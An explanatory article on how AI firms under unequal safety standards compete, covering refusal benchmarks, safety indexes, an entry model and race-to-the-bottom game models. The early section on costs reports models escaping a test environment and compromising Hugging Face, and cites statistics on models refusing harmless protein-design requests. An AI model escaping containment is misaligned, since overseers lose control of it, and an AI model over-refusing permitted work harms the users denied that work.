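# Competition between AI firms with different safety standards

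## What it means for firms to compete under different safety standards

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for the same customers under different safety standards, because laws, public attention and their own promises constrain some more than others. Economists call such unequal rules for competitors regulatory asymmetry. It is an open question whether this asymmetry hurts the more careful companies and whether it eventually makes the whole industry less careful.

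In a simple example, two firms sell chatbots to the same programmers, hospitals and students at the same price. Firm A tests each new model for three months before release and trains it to refuse requests that might help someone make a weapon. Firm B tests for three weeks, and its models refuse very little. Both firms have a safety constraint, which is the level of safety a firm must reach to avoid a legal penalty, a loss of reputation or a breach of its own promise, but Firm A's is tighter.

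### What strictness costs, and what it may earn

A firm with stricter safety standards spends more time, staff and computing power on caution. Firms rarely publish how much, but OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave some figures in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company also could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, could carry out severe cyberattacks without human help. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Engineers rebuilt the environments in which models run code.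 Automated monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. These are the company's own estimates, and none of them is in dollars or lost customers.

A also refuses some harmless requests, which gives the customers who made them a reason to try B. In an automated pipeline, a single refusal can stop the whole job. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design prompts in May 2026. A third of the prompts concerned ordinary human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused these harmless requests 76.6% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused them 57.9% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 3.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20.

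A firm's safety-performance trade-off is the usefulness or speed it gives up to make its product safer. The refusal data suggest that this trade-off is not fixed, and that some of the lost usefulness comes from models failing to distinguish harmless prompts from dangerous ones. Grok refused 81.7% of the prompts about toxins and the most tightly controlled pathogens while refusing almost none of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts more than twice as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although both versions already refused every prompt in the most dangerous group.

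In return, A may get trust, fewer accidents and an easier time when regulation arrives. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, lay out the standard economic argument that buyers who care about safety and can judge it will pay more for a safer product, while unsafe products lead to lawsuits and a damaged reputation. They doubt that this works well for AI, because most buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, likewise expect customers to put features and performance ahead of safety, which they struggle to evaluate.

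Business buyers may give AI providers a reason to invest in safety. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a provider's general-purpose model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that downstream firms like the bank bear the losses if their products misbehave. Under that assumption, the provider invests in safety because it can then charge those firms more for access. A few jurisdictions have also begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so a firm that already follows those practices has less to change.

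### Why the standards differ

One firm's safety constraints may be tighter than another's for at least five reasons: legal thresholds, public scrutiny, voluntary promises, jurisdiction and the open release of models.

Some laws apply only to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, which tends to exempt small firms. Large firms also face more scrutiny, because their chatbots answer so many queries that the public is likely to discover failures that might go unnoticed at a small firm. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) combines both points in a model of an incumbent, already established in a market, and an entrant trying to win customers there. It assumes that the incumbent faces the tighter constraint, and finds that the entrant can then match the incumbent's performance with much less training data. The assumption about scrutiny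 is plausible, but the paper argues for it without measuring it.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and choosing safeguards, and its promises bind only that developer. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI paused some work on Astra under its own framework, as its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. Other developers have promised much less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies, found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer lower its safeguards if a rival's comparable model has weaker ones.

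So far, jurisdiction matters less than one might expect. The European Union has some of the strictest AI law, yet Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the index. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that Mistral scored 0.33 out of 4, while Anthropic came first with 2.66. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian models in how often they refused harmless prompts, but their test was too small to detect a moderate effect and included only one European model.

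The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or alter it. Publishing the weights puts the model beyond most constraints. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Z.ai can add protections to the service it hosts, but users who run the weights on their own hardware can remove any safeguard. This can make developers more careful before release. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed an open-weight release for extra safety tests because published weights "can't be pulled back", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025)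 reported.

A real firm can be stricter than its rivals about refusals and laxer about training. Anthropic leads the safety index, and its models refused far more than most in the biology test. But in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work, days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

### Two firms and a fine

Unequal rules might matter even to firms that would prefer to be careful. Suppose firms A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to be careful or careless. Each earns 3 if both are careful, but only 1 if both are careless, since neither gains a lead and both sell riskier products. If only one is careless, it gets to market first and earns 4, while its careful rival earns 0. These numbers are illustrative; Askell and colleagues describe the same kind of game using letters instead of numbers.

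The table gives A's profit and then B's, with the outcome the firms end up at in bold.

| Choices | No fine | Fine of 2 on either firm if careless | Fine of 2 on A alone if careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | **3, 3** | 3, 3 |
| A careless, B careful | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A careful, B careless | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | **0, 4** |
| Both careless | **1, 1** | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Without a fine, A earns one unit more by being careless, whatever B does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B is careless. The same is true for B, so both firms choose to be careless and each earns 1, although each would earn 3 if they could agree to be careful. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. When firms reach such a point step by step, each lowering its standards because its rivals have lowered theirs or may do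 so, the process is called a race to the bottom. The same process can occur between governments when they set their laws.

If a regulator fines any careless firm 2, A earns only 2 by being careless against a careful rival, less than the 3 it earns by being careful. Against a careless rival, it earns −1 by being careless and 0 by being careful. Both firms therefore become careful and earn 3 each, which is more than they earned without the fine, and neither has to pay it. The regulator has in effect set a safety floor, a minimum level of safety for everyone. Any fine above 1 would work, provided that the regulator always catches careless firms. If it catches only half of them, a fine of 2 costs a careless firm 1 on average, so a firm earns the same whether it is careful or careless. A regulator can also use penalties other than fines. In *Both eyes open* (2023), a model of AI companies under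 private regulators, a regulator can slow down the unsafe firms it catches.

Suppose instead that the fine applies only to A. A becomes careful, because that is now its better choice whatever B does. B faces no fine and stays careless, since it earns 4 that way and would earn 3 by being careful. A's profit falls to 0, from 1 when there was no rule, while B's rises from 1 to 4. If the profits reflect where customers went, most of them now use the careless firm's chatbot.

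These results depend on the payoffs. Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will be careful. Without a fine, care earns A an average of 3p, and carelessness earns it 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Carelessness therefore earns more however much A trusts B. But suppose buyers can recognise and avoid a careless product, so that a lone careless firm earns 2 instead of 4. Carelessness then earns an average of p + 1, and care is the better choice whenever p is above one half. A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B, and the firms may end up either both careful or both careless.

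Or suppose that the harm from careless products falls entirely on outsiders, so that two careless firms earn 3 each, the same as two careful ones. Each firm still does better by being careless, but now the firms lose nothing when both are careless, so they have no reason to ask for a rule against it. Much of the difference between the conclusions of formal models of AI competition comes from their assumptions about who bears the harm from an unsafe product.

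The table also leaves out that real firms choose degrees of care and meet repeatedly, which gives them chances to reward or punish each other. Askell and colleagues point out that their analysis depends on at least a moderate advantage from being first, and that later entrants have done better in many markets.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The complaint that lax firms "undercut" careful ones can mean that the laxer firm wins customers, that the stricter firm relaxes its standards, or that the law weakens. Each can happen without the others. The laxer firm might take half of the stricter firm's customers while the stricter firm keeps its promises, out of conviction or because the law requires it to. The stricter firm might relax its standards before losing any customers because it expects to lose them. A government might loosen its rules for fear of foreign competition before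 any firm has changed its behaviour.

Sales figures are the obvious evidence about customers, but they are hard to interpret because lax products tend to differ from strict ones in other ways too. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that companies were moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones even before Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3. Low price is enough to explain the move, and laxity is an unlikely reason in Moonshot's case, since its earlier Kimi K2.6 refused more of the biology prompts than any other model Weidener and colleagues tested. The American government also contributed when its attempt to keep Anthropic's Fable model from foreigners made the model unavailable everywhere for three weeks. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (2026) says this led many companies to try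 open-weight alternatives. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) notes that some buyers even regard open-weight models as safer. An experiment can hold price and quality fixed and vary only safety, though its participants risk far less than a hospital choosing a supplier.

Outsiders can more easily observe whether stricter firms relax their standards, since safety frameworks are public and dated. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases adding conditions about competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The firms' motives are much harder to establish. In its revised policy of February 2026, quoted in Axios'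 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This argument concerns danger rather than lost sales, and an outsider cannot tell from the document which mattered more to the company. OpenAI acted more cautiously six months later, pausing while it had a stock-market listing in prospect.

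Formal models can show that firms would relax their safety standards under stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) surveys several models in which the value of arriving first weakens safety. It also covers one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the shared risk of disaster is low but cannot keep racing if it is high. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by contrast, competition among downstream firms generally raises the provider's spending on safety.

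Statutes and their amendments show whom a rule covers and whether it has been weakened, but seldom why. Bengio and colleagues say that firms may relocate to avoid stricter rules, which is one difficulty of governing AI across borders. Askell and colleagues think AI companies could relocate fairly easily, though they also cite research in which competition between governments raised standards. Older industries provide a longer record for comparison. Drug makers also race to market, and Askell and colleagues credit regulators, courts and buyers with keeping that race from destroying safety. Grey and Segerie point out that the comparison is limited because a new drug needs a regulator's approval before anyone can sell it, while most AI products do not.

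## A model of market entry in which the newcomer faces weaker constraints

A company with a large lead in training data should be hard to catch, because more data makes a better model, a better model attracts more users, and their conversations supply more data. Jagadeesan and colleagues model how far a tighter safety constraint on the incumbent than on the newcomer can erode that lead.

The model covers only one sense of "undercutting", in which the laxer firm wins customers. Neither firm chooses how tight its constraint is or responds to what the other does. An unsafe product damages only the firm's reputation. Users do not mind it, and the model does not include outsiders. The firm loses nothing until it crosses its limit, and the damage beyond that limit is so great that no firm crosses it.

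### Two targets for one model

Exact results about how language models learn are hard to prove, so Jagadeesan and colleagues study linear regression instead. Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding the results. It is far simpler than a language model, but its errors can shrink with more data in the same regular pattern that researchers have measured in language models.

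Each input in the model is a user's query, represented as a long list of features. Every query has two ideal outputs: the most useful, given by the performance weights β₁, and the safest, given by the safety weights β₂. Suppose, for example, that the output is an answer's level of detail, from 0 to 10. If a user asks about handling a dangerous chemical, the most useful answer might score 10 and the safest 5.

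Each firm starts with a set of unlabelled queries. It picks a share α of them at random and labels these with the most useful output, and the remaining 1 − α with the safest output. Real developers face a similar choice because labelling is expensive, and money spent on examples of harmless answers cannot be spent on examples of helpful ones.

The firm then uses ridge regression to fit a single set of weights to all its labelled queries. Ordinary regression finds the weights that give the smallest average squared error on the training examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, which makes the fit less likely to follow chance patterns in the sample. The firm sets both α and the strength of the penalty.

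A firm's performance loss is the average squared distance between its output and the most useful output, and its safety loss is the average squared distance between its output and the safest output. A firm's safety constraint, τ, is the highest safety loss it can have without damaging its reputation, so a higher τ means a laxer constraint. The entrant has a higher τ than the incumbent. Each firm makes its performance loss as low as its τ allows, and all users go to the firm with the lower performance loss. The market-entry threshold is the smallest number of queries at which the entrant's performance loss is no higher than the incumbent's.

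The model covers only values of τ that let a firm use at least half of its labels for performance, so it excludes very strict constraints.

### Why unlimited data does not save the incumbent

Suppose that the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant has no safety constraint. With unlimited data there is no sampling noise to guard against, so the incumbent drops the penalty. Its fitted weights are then a weighted average of the two targets, αβ₁ + (1 − α)β₂. If it labels 80% of its queries for performance, its answer to the chemical question scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, one fifth of the way from the most useful answer to the safest. More data would not change this score, because every new batch contains the same 80:20 mixture.

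The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let L∗ be the average squared distance between the two targets. The incumbent's output misses the performance target by a fraction 1 − α of the distance and the safety target by a fraction α. Squaring gives a performance loss of (1 − α)²L∗ and a safety loss of α²L∗. The incumbent raises α until its safety loss reaches the limit, where α²L∗ = τ, so α = √(τ/L∗). With this value of α, the performance loss is

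G = (1 − √(τ/L∗))² L∗ = (√L∗ − √τ)².

G is the loss that remains however much data the incumbent collects. It disappears only when τ is as large as L∗, since the incumbent can then label everything for performance. The short proof beneath the paper's first theorem leaves out the square in the formula, but the full proof in the appendix and the later theorem on finite data both include it.

The entrant labels everything for performance, so its only handicap is a shortage of data. Its loss falls roughly as n^(−ν), where n is its number of queries and the scaling exponent ν measures how efficiently data reduce error. The paper's first theorem is that the entrant catches up when n^(−ν) equals G, or n = G^(−1/ν). Jagadeesan and colleagues take their value for ν, 0.34, from a 2022 study of language models by Hoffmann and colleagues. The table uses that value, sets L∗ to 1 and ignores constant factors.

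| Incumbent's constraint τ | Share labelled for performance α | Remaining loss G | Market-entry threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.09 | about 1,200 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.04 | about 12,900 |
| 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.01 | about 763,000 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 0 | no amount is enough |

The theorem leaves the constant factors unspecified, so these figures are relative sizes, and 12,900 is not a number of documents or conversations. The ratio between rows is more informative. Relaxing the incumbent's constraint from 0.64 to 0.81 cuts its remaining loss to a quarter, and the entrant then needs about 59 times as much data.

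The threshold moves so much because the exponent is small. Extra data reduce error only slowly, so the newcomer needs far more data to match even a slight improvement by the incumbent. The results are just as sensitive to the exponent. Lowering ν from 0.34 to 0.28 raises the threshold for τ = 0.64 from 12,900 to about 98,000.

The threshold also depends on the distance between the two targets. If useful answers and safe answers were more alike, so that L∗ fell from 1 to 0.81 while τ stayed at 0.64, G would fall to 0.01 and the threshold would again be about 763,000. The constraint would hardly hurt the incumbent, because most of what made its model safe would also make it useful. A newcomer's gain from a weaker constraint therefore increases with the conflict between safety and usefulness.

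### When the incumbent's data are limited

No company has unlimited data, so the paper's fourth theorem gives the incumbent a finite stock and leaves the entrant unconstrained. The amount of data the entrant needs then scales as a power of the incumbent's stock, and as that stock grows, the exponent falls from 1 to about 0.75 and then to 0. The thresholds below use the same values as before (L∗ = 1, τ = 0.64, ν = 0.34) and again leave out constants.

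| Incumbent's data | Data the entrant needs | Exponent at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | about 3,200 | about 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | about 12,900 | 0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 12,900 | 0 |

In this example, the exponent changes when the incumbent has about 114 queries and again when it has about 65,000. Below 114 queries, the laxer constraint gives the smaller entrant no advantage, because both firms make most of their errors from having too little data. The incumbent can also still learn much of what it needs to know about performance from examples labelled for safety.

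Between the two points, the incumbent has a problem the entrant does not, because a fifth of its examples carry safety labels that act as noise when it tries to predict the most useful output. If the incumbent uses too weak a penalty, it fits the individual safety labels, and its loss settles near 0.2 instead of 0.04. A stronger penalty prevents this but also slows what the incumbent learns about performance. With the best compromise, its loss falls with an exponent of ν/(ν + 1), or about 0.25, while the entrant's still falls with an exponent of 0.34. Doubling the data therefore cuts the incumbent's loss by about 16% and the entrant's by about 21%. Each time the incumbent doubles its data, the entrant needs only about 68% more data to match the resulting percentage drop in loss.

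Once the incumbent has more than 65,000 data points, most of its loss comes from the mixture of labels, and more data barely reduces that loss. The amount of data the entrant needs therefore stops growing.

Jagadeesan and colleagues call these patterns multi-objective scaling laws. The patterns are the least tested part of the argument. Researchers have measured how a language model's error shrinks when all its data serve one goal, and linear regression reproduces that pattern well. It is unknown whether linear regression also reproduces the slowdown when the data serve two goals. Jagadeesan and colleagues list that comparison as future work in slides for a talk on the paper. The case of the incumbent with unlimited data depends less on the slowdown, because the remaining loss G comes from the mixture of labels and the entrant has only one goal.

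The basic version also measures each firm's safety as though the firm had unlimited data. An appendix drops this simplification. The result for an incumbent with unlimited data is unchanged. The other results hold only as upper limits on what the entrant needs, and only under an extra assumption about the two targets. Without the simplification, a firm with very little data may also be unable to meet its safety constraint at all, a difficulty the basic version leaves out.

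### When the entrant has a constraint too

Most newcomers face some scrutiny. In the paper's fifth theorem, both firms are constrained, the entrant less strictly, and the incumbent again has unlimited data. The entrant now has a remaining loss of its own, and it must keep the extra loss from its limited data within the gap D between the incumbent's remaining loss and its own. The next table keeps the incumbent's constraint at 0.64 and tightens the entrant's step by step.

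| Entrant's constraint τ | Gap D | Data the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.04 | about 12,900 |
| 0.96 | 0.0396 | about 13,300 |
| 0.81 | 0.03 | about 100,000 |
| 0.72 | 0.017 | about 1.4 million |
| 0.65 | 0.0025 | about 3.8 billion |

A very loose constraint hardly burdens the entrant. When the gap is wide, the data it needs grow as D^(−2.94), so halving the gap multiplies the requirement by nearly 8. When the gap is narrow, the exponent is −3.94, and halving the gap multiplies the requirement by about 15 if the entrant's own remaining loss is held fixed. The exponent changes because the entrant also has to label some queries for safety, which exposes it to the noise problem described above.

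Jagadeesan and colleagues add that the exponent could become steeper still for very narrow gaps, but by their formulas this cannot happen when ν is 0.34. It would require δ, which measures how few features the targets depend on, to be above 1, and at that value of ν, δ has to be below 0.34.

The entrant's advantage in this model comes entirely from the difference between the two constraints. If they are equal, the entrant needs as much data as the incumbent to match it, so no finite amount is enough against an incumbent with unlimited data.

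### Easier entry, less safety

The model implies that closer scrutiny of dominant firms makes entry easier and the market more competitive, which could ease competition authorities' worry that a few companies will dominate AI. But newcomers enter by committing safety violations that would have damaged the incumbent's reputation. In 2024, Jagadeesan and colleagues wrote that this "leads to a race to the bottom for safety". The journal version, *Safety versus performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025), says only that it "may lead" to one.

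The softer wording fits the model better, though it is still stronger than the theorems support. The incumbent never lowers its standards in response to the entrant, and safety declines only because customers switch. In the example with τ = 0.64, each user who switches to an unconstrained entrant goes from a safety loss of 0.64 to a loss of 1, so the average product in use becomes less safe.

An incumbent could gain by lobbying to weaken its safety rule or to extend it to newcomers, with opposite effects on safety. If it persuaded regulators to accept 0.81 instead of 0.64, a newcomer would need 59 times as much data to catch up. Extending the rule to the newcomer would protect the incumbent even better. We cannot tell from the model which it would choose, because Jagadeesan and colleagues deliberately leave out the firms' strategic decisions.

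In this model, a safety floor that covers every firm stops customers from drifting to a less safe product, but it also removes the newcomer's only advantage. A floor somewhat laxer than the incumbent's standard is a compromise, but the last table shows that it can still hinder entrants. A floor of 0.96 barely affects them, while one of 0.72, which is still laxer than the incumbent's 0.64, multiplies the data they need by more than 100.

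### Do users choose on performance alone?

Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that all users ask the same mix of questions, that they care only about performance once a firm is within its safety limit, and that price plays no part.

Experiments give this some support, since they show that people dislike refusals, one product of safety training. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of chatbot refusals, direct refusals drew the most negative reactions on every dimension, and partial compliance drew the mildest. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared people who met refusals with people who met none. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Even so, average satisfaction across all answers was slightly lower than among people who met no refusals (3.21 against 3.38). Refusals did not noticeably change how people felt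 about the ordinary answers.

However, users can dislike refusals and still care about safety. A refusal often protects someone other than the user. A bank choosing a supplier may also have more reason than a student at home to want a cautious AI model. Other economic models assume that buyers pay for safety, but entry can reduce safety in those too. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the threat of a new provider generally lowers the existing provider's investment in safety.

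Differences among users would probably help newcomers, who could specialise in the questions one group cares about, or in users who value safety for its own sake, without having to beat the incumbent overall. The effect of price is less clear. A newcomer could sell a weaker model cheaply, but Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that the incumbent could do the same.

### How much does safety cost in performance?

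The incumbent's remaining loss exists only because safe answers and useful answers differ. Machine-learning researchers have measured something similar in real models and call it the safety tax, or alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance doesn't drop.

Safety training does weaken a model's other abilities, but the size of this tax varies a great deal with the method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues in which training on human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. In another study it covers, Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. According to the survey,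 remedies have reduced the tax but not quite removed it.

Part of the loss seems to come from unsuitable training examples rather than from a conflict between safety and usefulness. Developers often take safety examples from another model or from human writers, whose style differs from the trained model's. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a method that rewrites the examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, the method improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one dataset and 21.2% with another, while safety held steady. The model lost more reasoning ability when the examples differed more from its own style.

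*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, an Apple project, varies how strongly safety training affects a model depending on the context. It reduced the alignment tax, the performance a model loses to safety training, by 8 percentage points compared with standard safety training.

Such methods would matter a great deal in the market Jagadeesan and colleagues describe. If a technique halved the incumbent's remaining loss at the same level of safety, an unconstrained entrant would need nearly 8 times as much data. The entrant would gain nothing from the technique, because it does no safety training. Research that reduces the loss at a given level of safety therefore puts lax competitors at a disadvantage, even if they are free to copy it.

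The opposite error is also possible, because safety measures can lose a firm customers in ways that no test of reasoning would detect. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals. The entry model does not include time, so a firm that tests for three months competes on the same terms as one that tests for three weeks.

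The conflict also depends on what "safety" means. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect similar results when safety means protecting privacy or behaving well on the worst possible queries. They expect a different result when safety means performing well for every group of users, if a single model could serve all the groups perfectly. An incumbent with unlimited data would find that model and satisfy its critics without losing any customers.

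### Is the newcomer always the laxer firm?

Every result so far depends on the entrant having the weaker constraint. Some laws do constrain smaller firms less. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which Jagadeesan and colleagues cite, places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. But neither such laws nor the closer public scrutiny of large firms can explain a firm's voluntary promises. Anthropic also does not fit the assumption that entrants are less constrained, since it entered after OpenAI and leads the safety index.

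Under the same formulas, a stricter newcomer could never match an incumbent with unlimited data, however much data it collected, because its remaining loss would be larger than the incumbent's. If such newcomers succeed in practice, something outside the model must be helping them, such as better research, a different group of customers or buyers who want safety.

A small company does not always get less attention than a large one. An open-weight model from a little-known developer can gain many users within days, and reporters and researchers can test it as thoroughly as any other. The assumption that a newcomer faces weaker constraints is most plausible for a firm with few users, little computing power and no reputation to lose.

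### What happens after entry

The threshold describes when the entrant catches up with the incumbent. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether the entrant can survive in the long run, and their explanation of the incumbent's disadvantage gives a reason to doubt that it can. If large firms face tighter constraints because they are large, a newcomer that wins the market will soon face them too.

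Suppose success subjects the entrant that matched the incumbent with 12,900 queries and no constraint to the incumbent's constraint of 0.64. It would then have to label a fifth of its data for safety. Because it has so little data, its performance loss would rise from 0.04 to about 0.06 by the paper's formulas, again without constants. The old incumbent, with unlimited data, would still be at 0.04, so the users would go back to it. To keep them, the newcomer would need about 65,000 queries, five times what it needed to enter.

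The newcomer might collect that data in time, since its new users would supply some of it. This depends largely on how quickly scrutiny increases as the firm grows. If regulators and reporters take years to notice its growth, it can build up its data while it is still lightly constrained. If they notice at once, the weaker constraint gains it little more than a brief market lead. Meanwhile, the former incumbent, now smaller, might attract less scrutiny.

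## Models of races to be first, and why safety falls in them

Jagadeesan and colleagues set each firm's safety constraint in advance, so the incumbent in their model cannot loosen its constraint when a less strict rival enters. In models of technology races, each developer chooses its own level of safety, taking its rivals' choices into account. Most of these models have a single prize for the first developer to build a very powerful AI system. Economists often call that system artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Race models are therefore more useful for studying whether careful developers will lower their safety standards than for predicting which chatbot customers will buy.

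### How a lead pays for safety

Much of this literature builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. A team can therefore make up for lower capability by reducing safety by the same amount. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to safety in deciding who wins.

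The winner's system works with probability s, which depends only on the winner's safety, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins with a working system, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up holds back as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader picks the highest level that keeps the runner-up out:

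leader's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1.

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance. If the leader with the 0.1 lead raised its safety level to 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth 0.4 to the runner-up, compared with 0.25 for holding back, so it would cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium through a race to the bottom, cutting safety in small steps.

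They do not study rules that bind only some teams, but such a rule is easy to add to their payoffs. The table adds a safety floor of 0.5 to the case of two teams with the narrow lead of 0.1 and e = 0.5.

| Who must obey the floor | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| Leader only | Runner-up | just under 0.4 | just over 60% |
| Runner-up only | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |
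| Both | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |

If a safety rule binds only the leader, the laxer runner-up wins the race. The risk still falls, because the runner-up only has to undercut the leader's new, higher safety level by 0.1. Binding only the runner-up works as well as binding both, because the runner-up's threat to cut corners kept the leader's safety low. On these assumptions, the exemption that raises risk is the one for a firm close behind the leader. A firm more than 0.5 behind poses no threat, and the leader would be completely safe with or without a rule.

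### When knowing your rivals makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they know no team's capability, including their own. They consider the second case fairly realistic because developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is. In that case, all teams choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its level slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, but makes each of its wins more dangerous. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, and teams are completely safe if μ is at least en.

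Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, μ and e | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they do not know where they stand. A team in that position bears the added risk of a safety cut every time it wins, but the cut changes the result only if a rival happens to be close. When two teams can see that they are close, both know that a small cut will decide the race. Teams that can see a wide gap are safer, but a leader cannot be more than completely safe, so the safety gained when gaps are wide does not make up for the safety lost when they are narrow.

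The second row shows that more information is not always worse. With low enmity, a team that knows it leads by 0.5 can choose complete safety. A team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above 0.67, even at maximum capability, because a rival might be just as capable.

Later work is more favorable to openness. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which revealing capabilities lowers the risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. So the 2013 result is a weak argument for secrecy, though it identifies the kind of race in which publishing capabilities could raise the risk.

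### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability depends on luck, and the only drawback of safety is that it sets a team back in the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for reducing the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone.

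Adding firms makes the race more dangerous even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 120 engineers. Two firms of 60 might each put 30 on speed and 30 on safety. If the same engineers were split among three firms of 40, each firm might still put 30 on speed, leaving only 10 for safety. The industry would then have 90 engineers on speed instead of 60, and the winning system would have a third as much safety work behind it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this splitting of resources fragmentation, and find that it raises both total speed and the chance of doom once somebody reaches AGI.

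Once the number of firms grows past a critical size, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. The firms still race, because letting a rival get there first is worse. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it is safe, and every firm loses 100 in the event of doom, whoever causes it. If the chance of doom is 30%, the winner expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. If it is 60%, the winner expects −20 and would be better off if nobody built AGI. But at that same 60%, a firm that stands aside while a rival builds it expects −60, which is 40 worse than winning.

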